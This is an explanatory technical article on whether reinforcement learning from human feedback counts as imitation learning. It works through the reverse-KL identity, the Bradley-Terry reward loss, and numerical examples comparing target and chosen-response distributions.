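# Is RLHF imitation learning? What the reverse-KL objective does and does not imitate

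## What do RLHF, imitation learning and reverse KL mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. Imitation learning is an older family of methods, many of them from robotics, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of someone who does it well. The two seem different because in RLHF the model learns from the scores its own answers receive, rather than by copying someone else's work.

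A short piece of algebra turns the quantity that RLHF maximises into a measure of how far the language model is from a particular target distribution over answers. Training then looks like copying the target, which is why people ask whether RLHF is imitation. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that RLHF is a form of imitation learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) had already classified it as inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of imitation learning that first infers a demonstrator's goal and then pursues it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces RLHF by contrasting it with copying, on the grounds that RLHF conveys what a better response looks like, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies a specific response to learn.

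All three describe much the same training procedure. They differ on what counts as "imitation" and which part of the training the word should describe.

### The RLHF pipeline

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and what it has written so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In Sun's mapping to reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that gives probabilities to actions is the policy, written π. The next state is simply the text with the new token appended. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

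A model pretrained on internet text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had RLHF and other training after pretraining, gave a two-sentence answer.

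The first of the three steps in the basic RLHF pipeline is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training makes those responses more probable by minimising −log π(y|x), averaged over the dataset. The resulting model is usually also the reference model, π_ref. Later training starts from π_ref and measures drift from it.

Next come the comparisons. Typically the reference model writes two responses to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one, which gives a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model r, a network that takes a prompt and a whole response and returns a single number, then learns to agree with the labellers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between the two scores:

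P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for that prompt. The trained reward model can score any response, including ones unlike those the labellers compared.

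In the last step the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is to maximise

E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The term E_π[r(x,y)] is the average score of the responses that the model writes. The KL term, defined below, is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over those same responses, and the coefficient β sets its weight. If the model writes a response ten times as often as the reference model does, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that response's reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training is prone to over-optimise a proxy unless it is constrained.

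In Lambert's account of current practice, RLHF is part of a middle stage of training that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, and developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The dispute about imitation concerns only the reinforcement learning at the end of that middle stage, since supervised fine-tuning is imitation by any definition.

### What imitation learning covers

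*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) defines the aim of imitation learning as a policy that reproduces the behaviour of experts who demonstrate a task. Its general formula is to choose the learner's policy that minimises D(q, p), where q is the distribution of behaviour that the expert's policy produces, p is the distribution that the learner's policy produces, and D is some measure of how much the two differ. The formula doesn't specify D or whether the data arrive before or during training, and the well-known methods differ on these two points.

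Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses ordinary supervised learning on a fixed record of situations and expert actions, training the learner to predict what the expert did in each situation. Osa and colleagues cite ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, as an early success. Its small neural network, with five hidden units, learned to turn camera images into driving actions. Xiao and colleagues agree with Sun that supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, with prefixes as the situations and tokens as the actions.

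When a cloned driver drifts towards the verge, it starts to see views that the human's recordings never contained, and its errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Training starts with a clone of the expert's own runs. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. These labelled states join the dataset, the next version of the learner trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. They tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The demonstrator can therefore be anything that can supply the right action in whatever state the learner reaches.

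Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's behaviour maximises some unknown reward and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes the standard method, apprenticeship learning, which recovers the reward and then runs reinforcement learning on it. The recovered reward may still be useful in situations where copying the expert's movements would fail. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot for which researchers recovered the penalty for placing a foot on different kinds of terrain. The robot's footstep planning then generalised to new terrain. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they have to solve a reinforcement learning problem again each time the reward estimate changes.

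Ho and Ermon (2016) avoid the repeated solving in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). Their method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and uses its output as the reward. Each round collects runs from the current learner, uses them to improve the discriminator, and takes one reinforcement learning step towards behaviour that the discriminator classes as the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of nine control tasks for behaviour cloning, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

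GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the simulator, about as many as plain reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon explain that GAIL explores randomly to determine which actions bring it closer to the expert, whereas with DAgger one can ask the expert.

So a method can be both imitation and reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes such methods as building an artificial reward so that they can use reinforcement learning to imitate. RLHF's use of PPO is therefore not an argument against reading it as imitation, since GAIL uses a close relative of PPO and is widely accepted as imitation learning.

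Sun argues that RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning because it also learns a reward from human data and then optimises it, in a setting where the learner can generate as many attempts as it likes. The analogy is weaker when it comes to the data. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separates two kinds of dataset: demonstrations, which experts write, and preference data, in which the model wrote the responses and people only ranked them. Classical inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what an expert did, whereas RLHF infers one from people's judgements of responses they didn't write and may be unable to write themselves.

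### Forward and reverse KL

The algebra behind the imitation reading uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over all y.

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the first distribution, p. Forward KL, KL(target‖learner), therefore averages over responses drawn from the target, while reverse KL, KL(learner‖target), averages over the learner's own responses.

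A case with three possible responses shows what the order does. Let the target give them probabilities (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), so that two responses are good and the one in the middle is nearly worthless. One candidate model is peaked: it has settled on one good response and hardly ever gives the other. Another is even, and gives all three equally often, the worthless one included. With natural logarithms:

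| Candidate | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Even | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is much lower for the even candidate. The peaked candidate scores badly mainly because it gives a probability of only 0.02 to a response that the target produces 49% of the time, which adds 0.49·log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to the sum. The response it overproduces subtracts 0.33. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked candidate. Underproducing a response has little effect on reverse KL, because the average is over the learner's own responses and the learner seldom produces that one. Reverse KL rises sharply when the learner often produces a response that the target rarely produces. The even candidate does this a third of the time, which adds 0.94.

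These tendencies are usually called mass-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Osa and colleagues describe the same contrast as averaging over several modes versus concentrating on one. The tendencies don't always hold. If the target gives the middle response 0.05 instead of 0.02, with the other two at 0.475 each, the even candidate has the lower divergence under reverse KL as well, at 0.40 versus 0.59. Both divergences reach their minimum of zero when the learner matches the target, so the direction matters when the learner cannot reach the target or has not reached it yet. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that the two directions share an optimum in theory, but that reaching it in practice would take full data coverage and unlimited computation.

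The two directions also require different information, which bears more directly on the question of imitation than the shape of the solution does. Minimising forward KL requires only samples from the target. The target's own probabilities appear only in a term that the learner cannot change, so minimising forward KL means maximising the average log-probability of the samples, as supervised fine-tuning does with demonstrations. Sun shows that matching whole responses is the same objective as predicting the next token in the demonstrations, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

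Minimising reverse KL requires a way to evaluate the target's probability for any response the learner generates, at least up to a constant factor, but it requires no samples from the target. A set of demonstrations doesn't provide these probabilities, because a response missing from the set may still be good. Imitation methods that minimise reverse KL therefore train a discriminator to estimate them. In RLHF, a reward model can score any response, and the target in the rewritten objective combines these scores with the reference model's probabilities.

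### Four tests, and two senses of the word

The table compares the methods above, in their standard forms, on four questions. Is there a demonstrator, meaning someone or something whose behaviour is the target? Is the training data fixed in advance? Does the learner train on the demonstrator's states or its own? Does the learner have to discover good behaviour by trial, or is it given the right action? The table also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on a known reward, such as the score in a game, for comparison.

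| Method | Demonstrator? | Data fixed in advance? | Whose states? | Discovery by trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | Yes | The demonstrator's | No |
| DAgger | Yes | No, the expert keeps labelling | Mostly the learner's | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL | Yes | The demonstrations are, the learner's attempts are not | The learner's | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on a known reward | No | No | The learner's | Yes |

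Only the demonstrator column separates all the imitation methods from ordinary reinforcement learning. The other three columns vary among imitation methods. They matter because people who hear a method called imitation tend to assume the whole top row applies, and picture safe, supervised copying from a fixed dataset, with no trial and error and no surprises. That assumption is already wrong for GAIL. For RLHF, each column needs to be checked separately, because a method could match the top row in one column and differ from it in another.

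The top row describes imitation in the narrow sense, which here means copying a fixed dataset of somebody's behaviour. The field uses the term more broadly, to include methods such as DAgger, whose dataset grows as the learner acts. The broad sense used here is matching some policy, by any means. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, give a close definition, which is minimising a given divergence between the agent's distribution and the expert's. They list forward KL, reverse KL and several other divergences that researchers have chosen, and note that an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm can typically handle the learner's side. Their definition still requires an expert, while in the broad sense the target can be any policy one can write down, whether or not anyone has ever acted on it.

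If imitation doesn't require an expert, only movement towards a policy that one can define, then the word no longer distinguishes between learning with an example and learning without one. For instance, a chess program that learns by playing itself and counting wins also has a best policy. Nobody has seen that policy, but training moves the program towards it, so the program would count as imitating perfect play.

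Xiao and colleagues use a stronger sense of imitation. They argue that RLHF imitates the chosen distribution, which is the distribution of responses that labellers preferred. Those responses are available in a dataset.

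## How is the RLHF objective turned into imitation?

Xiao and colleagues treat both stages of RLHF as imitation. In their derivation, training the reward model minimises a forward KL to fit a policy to the chosen responses, but this policy is defined only by a formula. Reinforcement learning then minimises a reverse KL to train a language model, which can generate text, to imitate that policy.

### From chosen responses to a reward model

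The derivation starts by building a policy out of the reward model. Let r_φ be a reward network with adjustable weights φ, and define

π_φ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_φ(x,y)) / Z_φ(x), with Z_φ(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_φ(x,y)), summed over all responses y.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by e raised to the response's score, then divides by the normalising sum Z_φ so that the results add up to one. Statisticians call a distribution built by scoring outcomes and then normalising an "energy-based model".

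Comparing two responses under π_φ is easy because Z_φ cancels in the ratio. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, that one is e (about 2.7) times as probable under π_φ. Finding the actual probability of either response is much harder, because Z_φ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, far too many to sum over directly. Sampling from π_φ is also difficult.

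Next, the derivation fits π_φ to the chosen distribution by forward KL, just as supervised fine-tuning fits an ordinary model to demonstrations:

KL(π_chosen‖π_φ) = E_chosen[log π_chosen(y|x)] − E_chosen[log π_φ(y|x)].

The weights φ don't affect the first term. In the second, log π_φ(y|x) expands to log π_ref(y|x) + r_φ(x,y) − log Z_φ(x), and φ doesn't affect log π_ref. So the quantity left to minimise is

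−E_chosen[r_φ(x,y)] + log Z_φ(x).

The first part rewards the network for giving chosen responses high scores. On its own, it would push every score up without limit. The log Z_φ term prevents this because it rises whenever any response's score rises, so the loss falls only if the chosen responses' scores rise relative to the others. So far, the procedure is behaviour cloning with an unusual learner.

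The loss still contains the impossible sum, and the third step replaces it with something that fits in a training batch. Call the scores of the chosen and the rejected response in a comparison r_c and r_r. The derivation uses these two responses alone in place of the sum over all responses, so log Z_φ becomes log(exp(r_c) + exp(r_r)). The loss for one comparison is then

−r_c + log(exp(r_c) + exp(r_r))

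= −log[exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r))]

= −log σ(r_c − r_r).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that RLHF pipelines already use to train their reward models. On this reading, a team that fits a reward model to comparisons is also approximately cloning the chosen responses into a policy it never runs.

### From the reward model to the RLHF objective

The fourth step turns π_φ into something usable. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies the version that uses reverse KL and describes the learner as seeking to imitate a fixed teacher. Here the teacher is π_φ and the student is an ordinary language model π_θ, with weights θ. Substituting the formula for π_φ into the reverse KL gives

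KL(π_θ‖π_φ) = E_πθ[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r_φ(x,y) + log Z_φ(x)]

= KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − E_πθ[r_φ(x,y)] + log Z_φ(x).

The student's weights don't affect log Z_φ, so minimising this expression is the same as maximising the average reward minus the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective with β = 1.

Proposition 4.1 of Xiao and colleagues puts the pieces together as a problem with two levels. At the inner level, π_φ is the energy-based policy that minimises KL(π_chosen‖π_φ). At the outer level, π_θ is the language model that minimises KL(π_θ‖π_φ). The proposition gives the equilibrium as

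π_θ = π_φ = π_chosen,

so that a fully trained language model would produce responses with exactly the frequencies of the chosen distribution. This is the basis for the paper's claim that RLHF "implicitly performs imitation learning on the preference data distribution".

The equilibrium follows from the two levels if the reward network and the language model are flexible enough. The reward network can bring the inner KL to zero by giving each response the score log(π_chosen(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), since the exponential then cancels π_ref and leaves π_chosen. The language model can bring the outer KL to zero by matching π_φ. It is less clear whether RLHF solves this two-level problem, because it trains its reward model with the pairwise loss instead of the inner level's forward KL.

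### The identity, line by line

The distillation step holds for any positive β and doesn't depend on how the reward model came about. The proof needs only the definition of KL and the rules of logarithms. Fix a prompt x and leave it out of the notation. Let r(y) be any function that gives a finite score to every response, and define

Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) and π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

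The policy π* is the target policy. The claim is that for every policy π which avoids responses that the reference model can never give,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Start from the left side and write both averages as sums over responses:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Both sums have the same weights π(y), so they combine into one, with β outside:

β·Σ π(y)·[r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

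Since r(y)/β equals log exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is a difference of two logarithms, which is the logarithm of a ratio:

β·Σ π(y)·log[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

By the definition of the target policy, the numerator is Z·π*(y):

β·Σ π(y)·log[Z·π*(y) / π(y)].

Now split the logarithm, turning the ratio upside down and changing its sign:

β·Σ π(y)·log Z − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The probabilities π(y) add up to one, so the first sum is simply log Z. The second is KL(π‖π*) by definition. The result is

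β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

None of these lines involves an approximation. The result is older than the imitation reading of RLHF. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derived it with π_ref as a prior belief and π* as the updated one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning, proves it "under any reward function". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in nearly the form above and notes that it is mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a distribution that is hard to sample from. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes the link as unsurprising because maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for doing the task well, is also a reverse KL minimisation.

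Xiao and colleagues' contribution is therefore the first half of the chain, which connects the target policy to the chosen responses. The identity alone does not involve chosen responses.

### Why log Z drops out

The sum Z depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π. Training changes only π, so β·log Z stays constant and doesn't affect which policy is best or the direction of any training step. The average of β·log Z over many prompts, each with its own Z, is also constant.

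Since KL(π‖π*) can't be negative, the objective is at most β·log Z, and only the target policy reaches that value. A network may be unable to represent the target exactly, but the identity holds for every policy, so the representable policy with the highest objective is still the one with the lowest reverse KL to the target.

Without log Z, a team can't tell how far the model is from the target. During training, it can estimate the left side of the identity from the model's own responses, their scores and their probabilities under two models, so the training curve shows whether the model is getting closer. But computing KL(π‖π*) also requires Z, which the team doesn't know.

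### Why any reward will do

The proof does not depend on where r came from. It could be a network fitted to human comparisons, a program that runs unit tests, or a count of the letter "e". The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective in the same reverse-KL form for a general reward, and notes that policy-gradient methods such as PPO can use rewards that were not learned from data. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the same identity for agents that do tasks such as shopping on a simulated website.

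If a program gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and β is 0.1, the target policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct answer by e^10, about 22,000, before normalising. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the target solves it 99.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward and a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL in the same sense as RLHF, even though no human has compared or demonstrated any answers.

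The identity also runs in the other direction. *Direct Preference Optimization* solves the formula for the reward and obtains

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Any policy that gives every response some probability is the target for some reward, namely β times the log of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. If we could compute how likely a particular human writer is to produce each response, and built the reward from those probabilities, the target would be exactly that writer's distribution. A reward that counted letters would instead make the target a policy that resembles nobody. The algebra is the same in both cases, so whether the target is a person, a dataset or neither depends on where the reward came from.

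Different rewards can also have the same target. Adding the same constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each exponential and Z by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this for a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. The overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine, therefore does not affect the target.

If labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the target can be written in terms of their preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) writes it as the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(a(y)/β), where a(y) is the average log-odds that a labeller prefers y to another response. This raises the probability of responses that usually win their comparisons and lowers the probability of those that usually lose. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the target the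 "reward-tilted reference" and adds that the objective must contain the KL penalty. When β is zero, the formula for π* is undefined because it divides by β.

### Three responses, worked through

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives the target policy:

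π* = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

The normalising sum weights each exponential by 1/3, so Z = 11.107/3 = 3.702 and log Z = 1.309.

Now take a different policy, π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and compute both sides of the identity. The average reward is 0.5·2 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·0 = 1.300. The divergence from the reference model is

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5·log(1.5) + 0.3·log(0.9) + 0.2·log(0.6) = 0.203 − 0.032 − 0.102 = 0.069,

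so the left side is 1.300 − 0.069 = 1.231. On the right side, the divergence from the target is

KL(π‖π*) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.665) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.245) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.090) = −0.143 + 0.061 + 0.160 = 0.078,

and 1.309 − 0.078 is again 1.231.

The table repeats the calculation for the reference model itself, for the target, and for a policy that always answers A.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Reward minus KL from reference | KL to target | log Z minus KL to target |
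|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 1.000 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.300 | 0.069 | 1.231 | 0.078 | 1.231 |
| Target (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 | 0.000 | 1.309 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0.901 | 0.408 | 0.901 |

Always answering A earns the most reward, but it has the lowest objective value of the four, below even the untrained reference model. The best policy under this objective still gives the worst response 9% of the time. A smaller β gives reward more weight. At β = 0.5 the target becomes (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), while at β = 2 it is (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), much closer to the reference.

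### What the pairwise shortcut assumes

Defining π_φ and distilling it by forward KL involve no approximation. The weak point is the approximation that replaces the sum over all responses with a sum over two of them.

The replacement is crude for any single comparison. To estimate Z from two responses, we average their exponentials, which differs from adding them only by a constant factor that training ignores. In the example, the true log Z is 1.309, but the estimate is 1.620 from A and B, 1.434 from A and C, and 0.620 from B and C.

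Poor individual estimates can still lead to the right answer over many comparisons. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the pairwise loss is ranking noise contrastive estimation, a recognised statistical method. The method takes one response from the distribution to be learned and one or more "noise" responses from another distribution that is easy to sample, then trains the model to tell the first from the noise. With a single noise response, the loss has the same pairwise form as the one above.

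A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose that the real response comes from π_chosen and the noise response is an independent draw from π_ref. Someone who sees the two responses a and b in random order should believe that a is the real one with probability

π_chosen(a)·π_ref(b) / [π_chosen(a)·π_ref(b) + π_chosen(b)·π_ref(a)],

which equals σ(s(a) − s(b)) with s(y) = log(π_chosen(y)/π_ref(y)). The pairwise loss is lowest when the network's score gaps match these, so the trained reward is r_φ = s plus a constant. Putting that into the formula for π_φ gives back π_chosen exactly. Under these sampling assumptions, then, the shortcut costs nothing in the limit of unlimited data and a flexible network, and Proposition 4.1 follows.

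Before that limit, the shortcut distorts training. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of log Z is correct on average when the "real" response comes from the current model. In preference data, that response comes from another source, so the gradients are biased until the model matches the data. To address this, they choose harder rejected responses, meaning ones that the current model scores highly, because these give more information about where log Z is large.

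Ordinary preference data don't meet the sampling assumptions, because the rejected response is not an independent draw from the reference model. The reference model typically generates both responses, but the labeller rejects one by comparing it with the other, so weak responses are rejected more often than strong ones. If the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the loss recovers the scores behind the labeller's choices, but showing whether these scores equal log(π_chosen/π_ref) requires a separate calculation.

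Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry loss both to learn a reward from comparisons and to clone the chosen distribution. The first use needs no justification from imitation learning, and the usual derivation of the loss doesn't involve Z_φ. The second use, which the equilibrium claim depends on, requires the rejected response to serve as random noise.

### The missing β

There is a smaller gap between the two halves of the chain. The energy-based policy at the start contains exp(r_φ), which amounts to fixing β at 1. The RLHF objective at the end has a β that the developer can set freely. When β isn't 1, the policy that the reward model has learned and the policy that reinforcement learning aims for are different:

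π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y))^(1/β).

With β below 1, the exponent exaggerates every difference between π_φ and the reference model. Suppose that reward training has gone perfectly and the chosen distribution is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). With β at 0.5, RLHF would instead train the model toward (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). Developers often use much lower values. Lambert lists a fixed β of 0.05 in open-instruct, an open-source training codebase. If the rewards keep the scale on which the Bradley-Terry loss puts them, the target at that value would give response B about twice in a billion answers. A model that reached this target wouldn't reproduce the chosen distribution, even if the pairwise shortcut were flawless.

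Defining π_φ with exp(r_φ/β) would fix the mismatch, but the third step would then produce −log σ((r_c − r_r)/β), which is not the loss normally used to train reward models. Training with this loss scales the learned rewards by β, which cancels the effect of β in the later objective. With the standard loss, the two halves of the derivation are consistent only at β = 1. The identity still holds despite the mismatch, since every positive β has its own target policy, but the mismatch undermines the claim that this target is the chosen distribution.

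When RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty, it moves a language model towards a target policy, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). That is enough for imitation in the broad sense of matching some policy. The argument so far doesn't establish whether the target is also a demonstrator, a source from which someone has actually collected responses.

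## Is the target policy the source of any dataset?

If the target policy were the distribution of chosen responses, RLHF would be copying a dataset that the team already has. The noise-contrastive calculation shows that the two are equal if rejected responses are random draws from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues make this assumption when they derive DPO as a special case of imitation, even though they describe comparison data as pairs of responses from one model, which labellers sort into chosen and rejected. If the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, sorted pairs can meet the assumption only when all responses to a prompt have the same score, and then there is nothing to learn from the labels.

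### What sorting does to the reference distribution

Suppose that the reference model writes two independent responses and a labeller picks one. The probability that the chosen response is y is

π_chosen(y) = 2·π_ref(y)·w(y), with w(y) = Σ π_ref(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all responses z.

Here w(y) is the win rate of y, the probability that the labeller prefers y to a random response from the reference model. The factor of 2 arises because y can be either the first response or the second.

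The earlier example has three responses, a uniform reference model and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Response A beats C with probability 0.881, B with probability 0.731 and another copy of A with probability 0.5. Each opponent is equally likely, so A's win rate is the average of the three, 0.704, and its share of the chosen responses is 2·(1/3)·0.704 = 0.469. B wins half of its comparisons and C wins 0.296 of them, so the chosen distribution is (0.469, 0.333, 0.197).

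A reward model fitted to many such comparisons recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0, up to a constant, because those rewards generated the labels. At β = 1, the target would equal the chosen distribution only if the fitted rewards matched log(π_chosen/π_ref), up to a constant. That log ratio is 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.52 for C, so the gaps between neighbouring responses would have to be 0.34 and 0.52, but the gaps between the fitted rewards are both 1.

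| Distribution | A, B, C | KL from it to the reference | KL from it to the chosen distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Chosen distribution | 0.469, 0.333, 0.197 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.266 | 0.086 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.658 | 0.369 |

The untrained reference model is closer to the chosen distribution than the target is, even at β = 1. The same is true under forward KL, which is 0.057 for the reference model and 0.094 for the target. So in this example, running RLHF to its optimum makes the model a worse copy of the chosen responses than it was before training.

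A larger β narrows the gap. When the differences in reward are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and 2w(y) is roughly exp((r(y) − r̄)/2), where r̄ is the average reward under the reference model. The chosen distribution is then approximately the target at β = 2. In the example, that target is (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), which is close to the chosen distribution. But no value of β gives an exact match. With a uniform reference model and evenly spaced rewards, the target's ratios of A to B and B to C are always equal, while in the chosen distribution they are 1.41 and 1.69.

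### At most twice as frequent

A win rate can't exceed 1, so no response can be more than twice as frequent among the chosen responses as in the reference model's output. If the reference model writes an answer once in a million attempts, at most two in a million chosen responses will be that answer, however much labellers like it. The target policy has no such limit, since a small enough β can make that answer most of its output.

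The factor of two limits the KL divergence from the chosen distribution to the reference model to log 2, or 0.69 nats. The true limit is lower because responses can't all be chosen at twice the rate the reference model produces them. If a group of responses makes up a fraction s of the reference model's output, the chosen response can belong to that group only if at least one of the two draws does, which happens with probability 2s − s². A labeller who never makes a mistake reaches this maximum for every top-scoring group at once, so no other labeller can move the chosen distribution further from the reference.

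For this perfect labeller, suppose also that responses are so varied that ties never occur. A response that outranks a fraction u of the reference model's output then has a win rate of u, and u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence is

∫ 2u·log(2u) du, taken from 0 to 1, = log 2 − 1/2 = 0.193.

Keeping the better of two responses is the n = 2 case of best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is the same 0.193 at n = 2. Earlier papers had treated this expression as exact. The actual divergence can be lower, but at n = 2 the gap is at most four times the probability of the reference model's most likely response, which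 is usually negligible for long free-form answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to other divergences, including Rényi divergence. The limiting case of Rényi divergence measures the largest ratio of probabilities, and the bound at n = 2 is again a factor of two.

Labelling errors and ties both bring the chosen distribution closer to the reference. In the example, a perfect labeller would produce the chosen distribution (0.556, 0.333, 0.111), which is 0.162 nats from the reference, while the Bradley-Terry labeller's distribution is only 0.057 nats away. The bound applies to the whole response and doesn't grow with its length.

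### How far RLHF runs travel

*Beyond RLHF* reports the KL divergence from the reference model after training on TL;DR, a benchmark for summarising Reddit posts. After RLHF, the divergence was 24.94 nats for Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and 24.38 nats for Pythia 6.9B. Across the six training methods the paper compares, the divergence ranged from 24 to 64 nats.

A divergence of 24.94 nats is about 130 times the bound. At that divergence, a response from the trained model is, by geometric average, nearly 70 billion times as probable under that model as under the reference model. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of at least 180 billion to reach it. A team could also fine-tune a model perfectly on chosen responses, collect new comparisons from the result and repeat. Each round could at most double a response's probability, so reaching 24.94 nats would take at least 36 rounds.

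The 0.19-nat bound doesn't strictly apply to these runs. The TL;DR comparisons are older than the Pythia models, so the summaries that labellers compared came from elsewhere, and their distribution could be far from the Pythia reference model. The bound would apply if a team collected fresh comparisons from its own reference model. The distribution of chosen responses would then be within 0.19 nats of that model, and an RLHF run of this kind would move much further from it.

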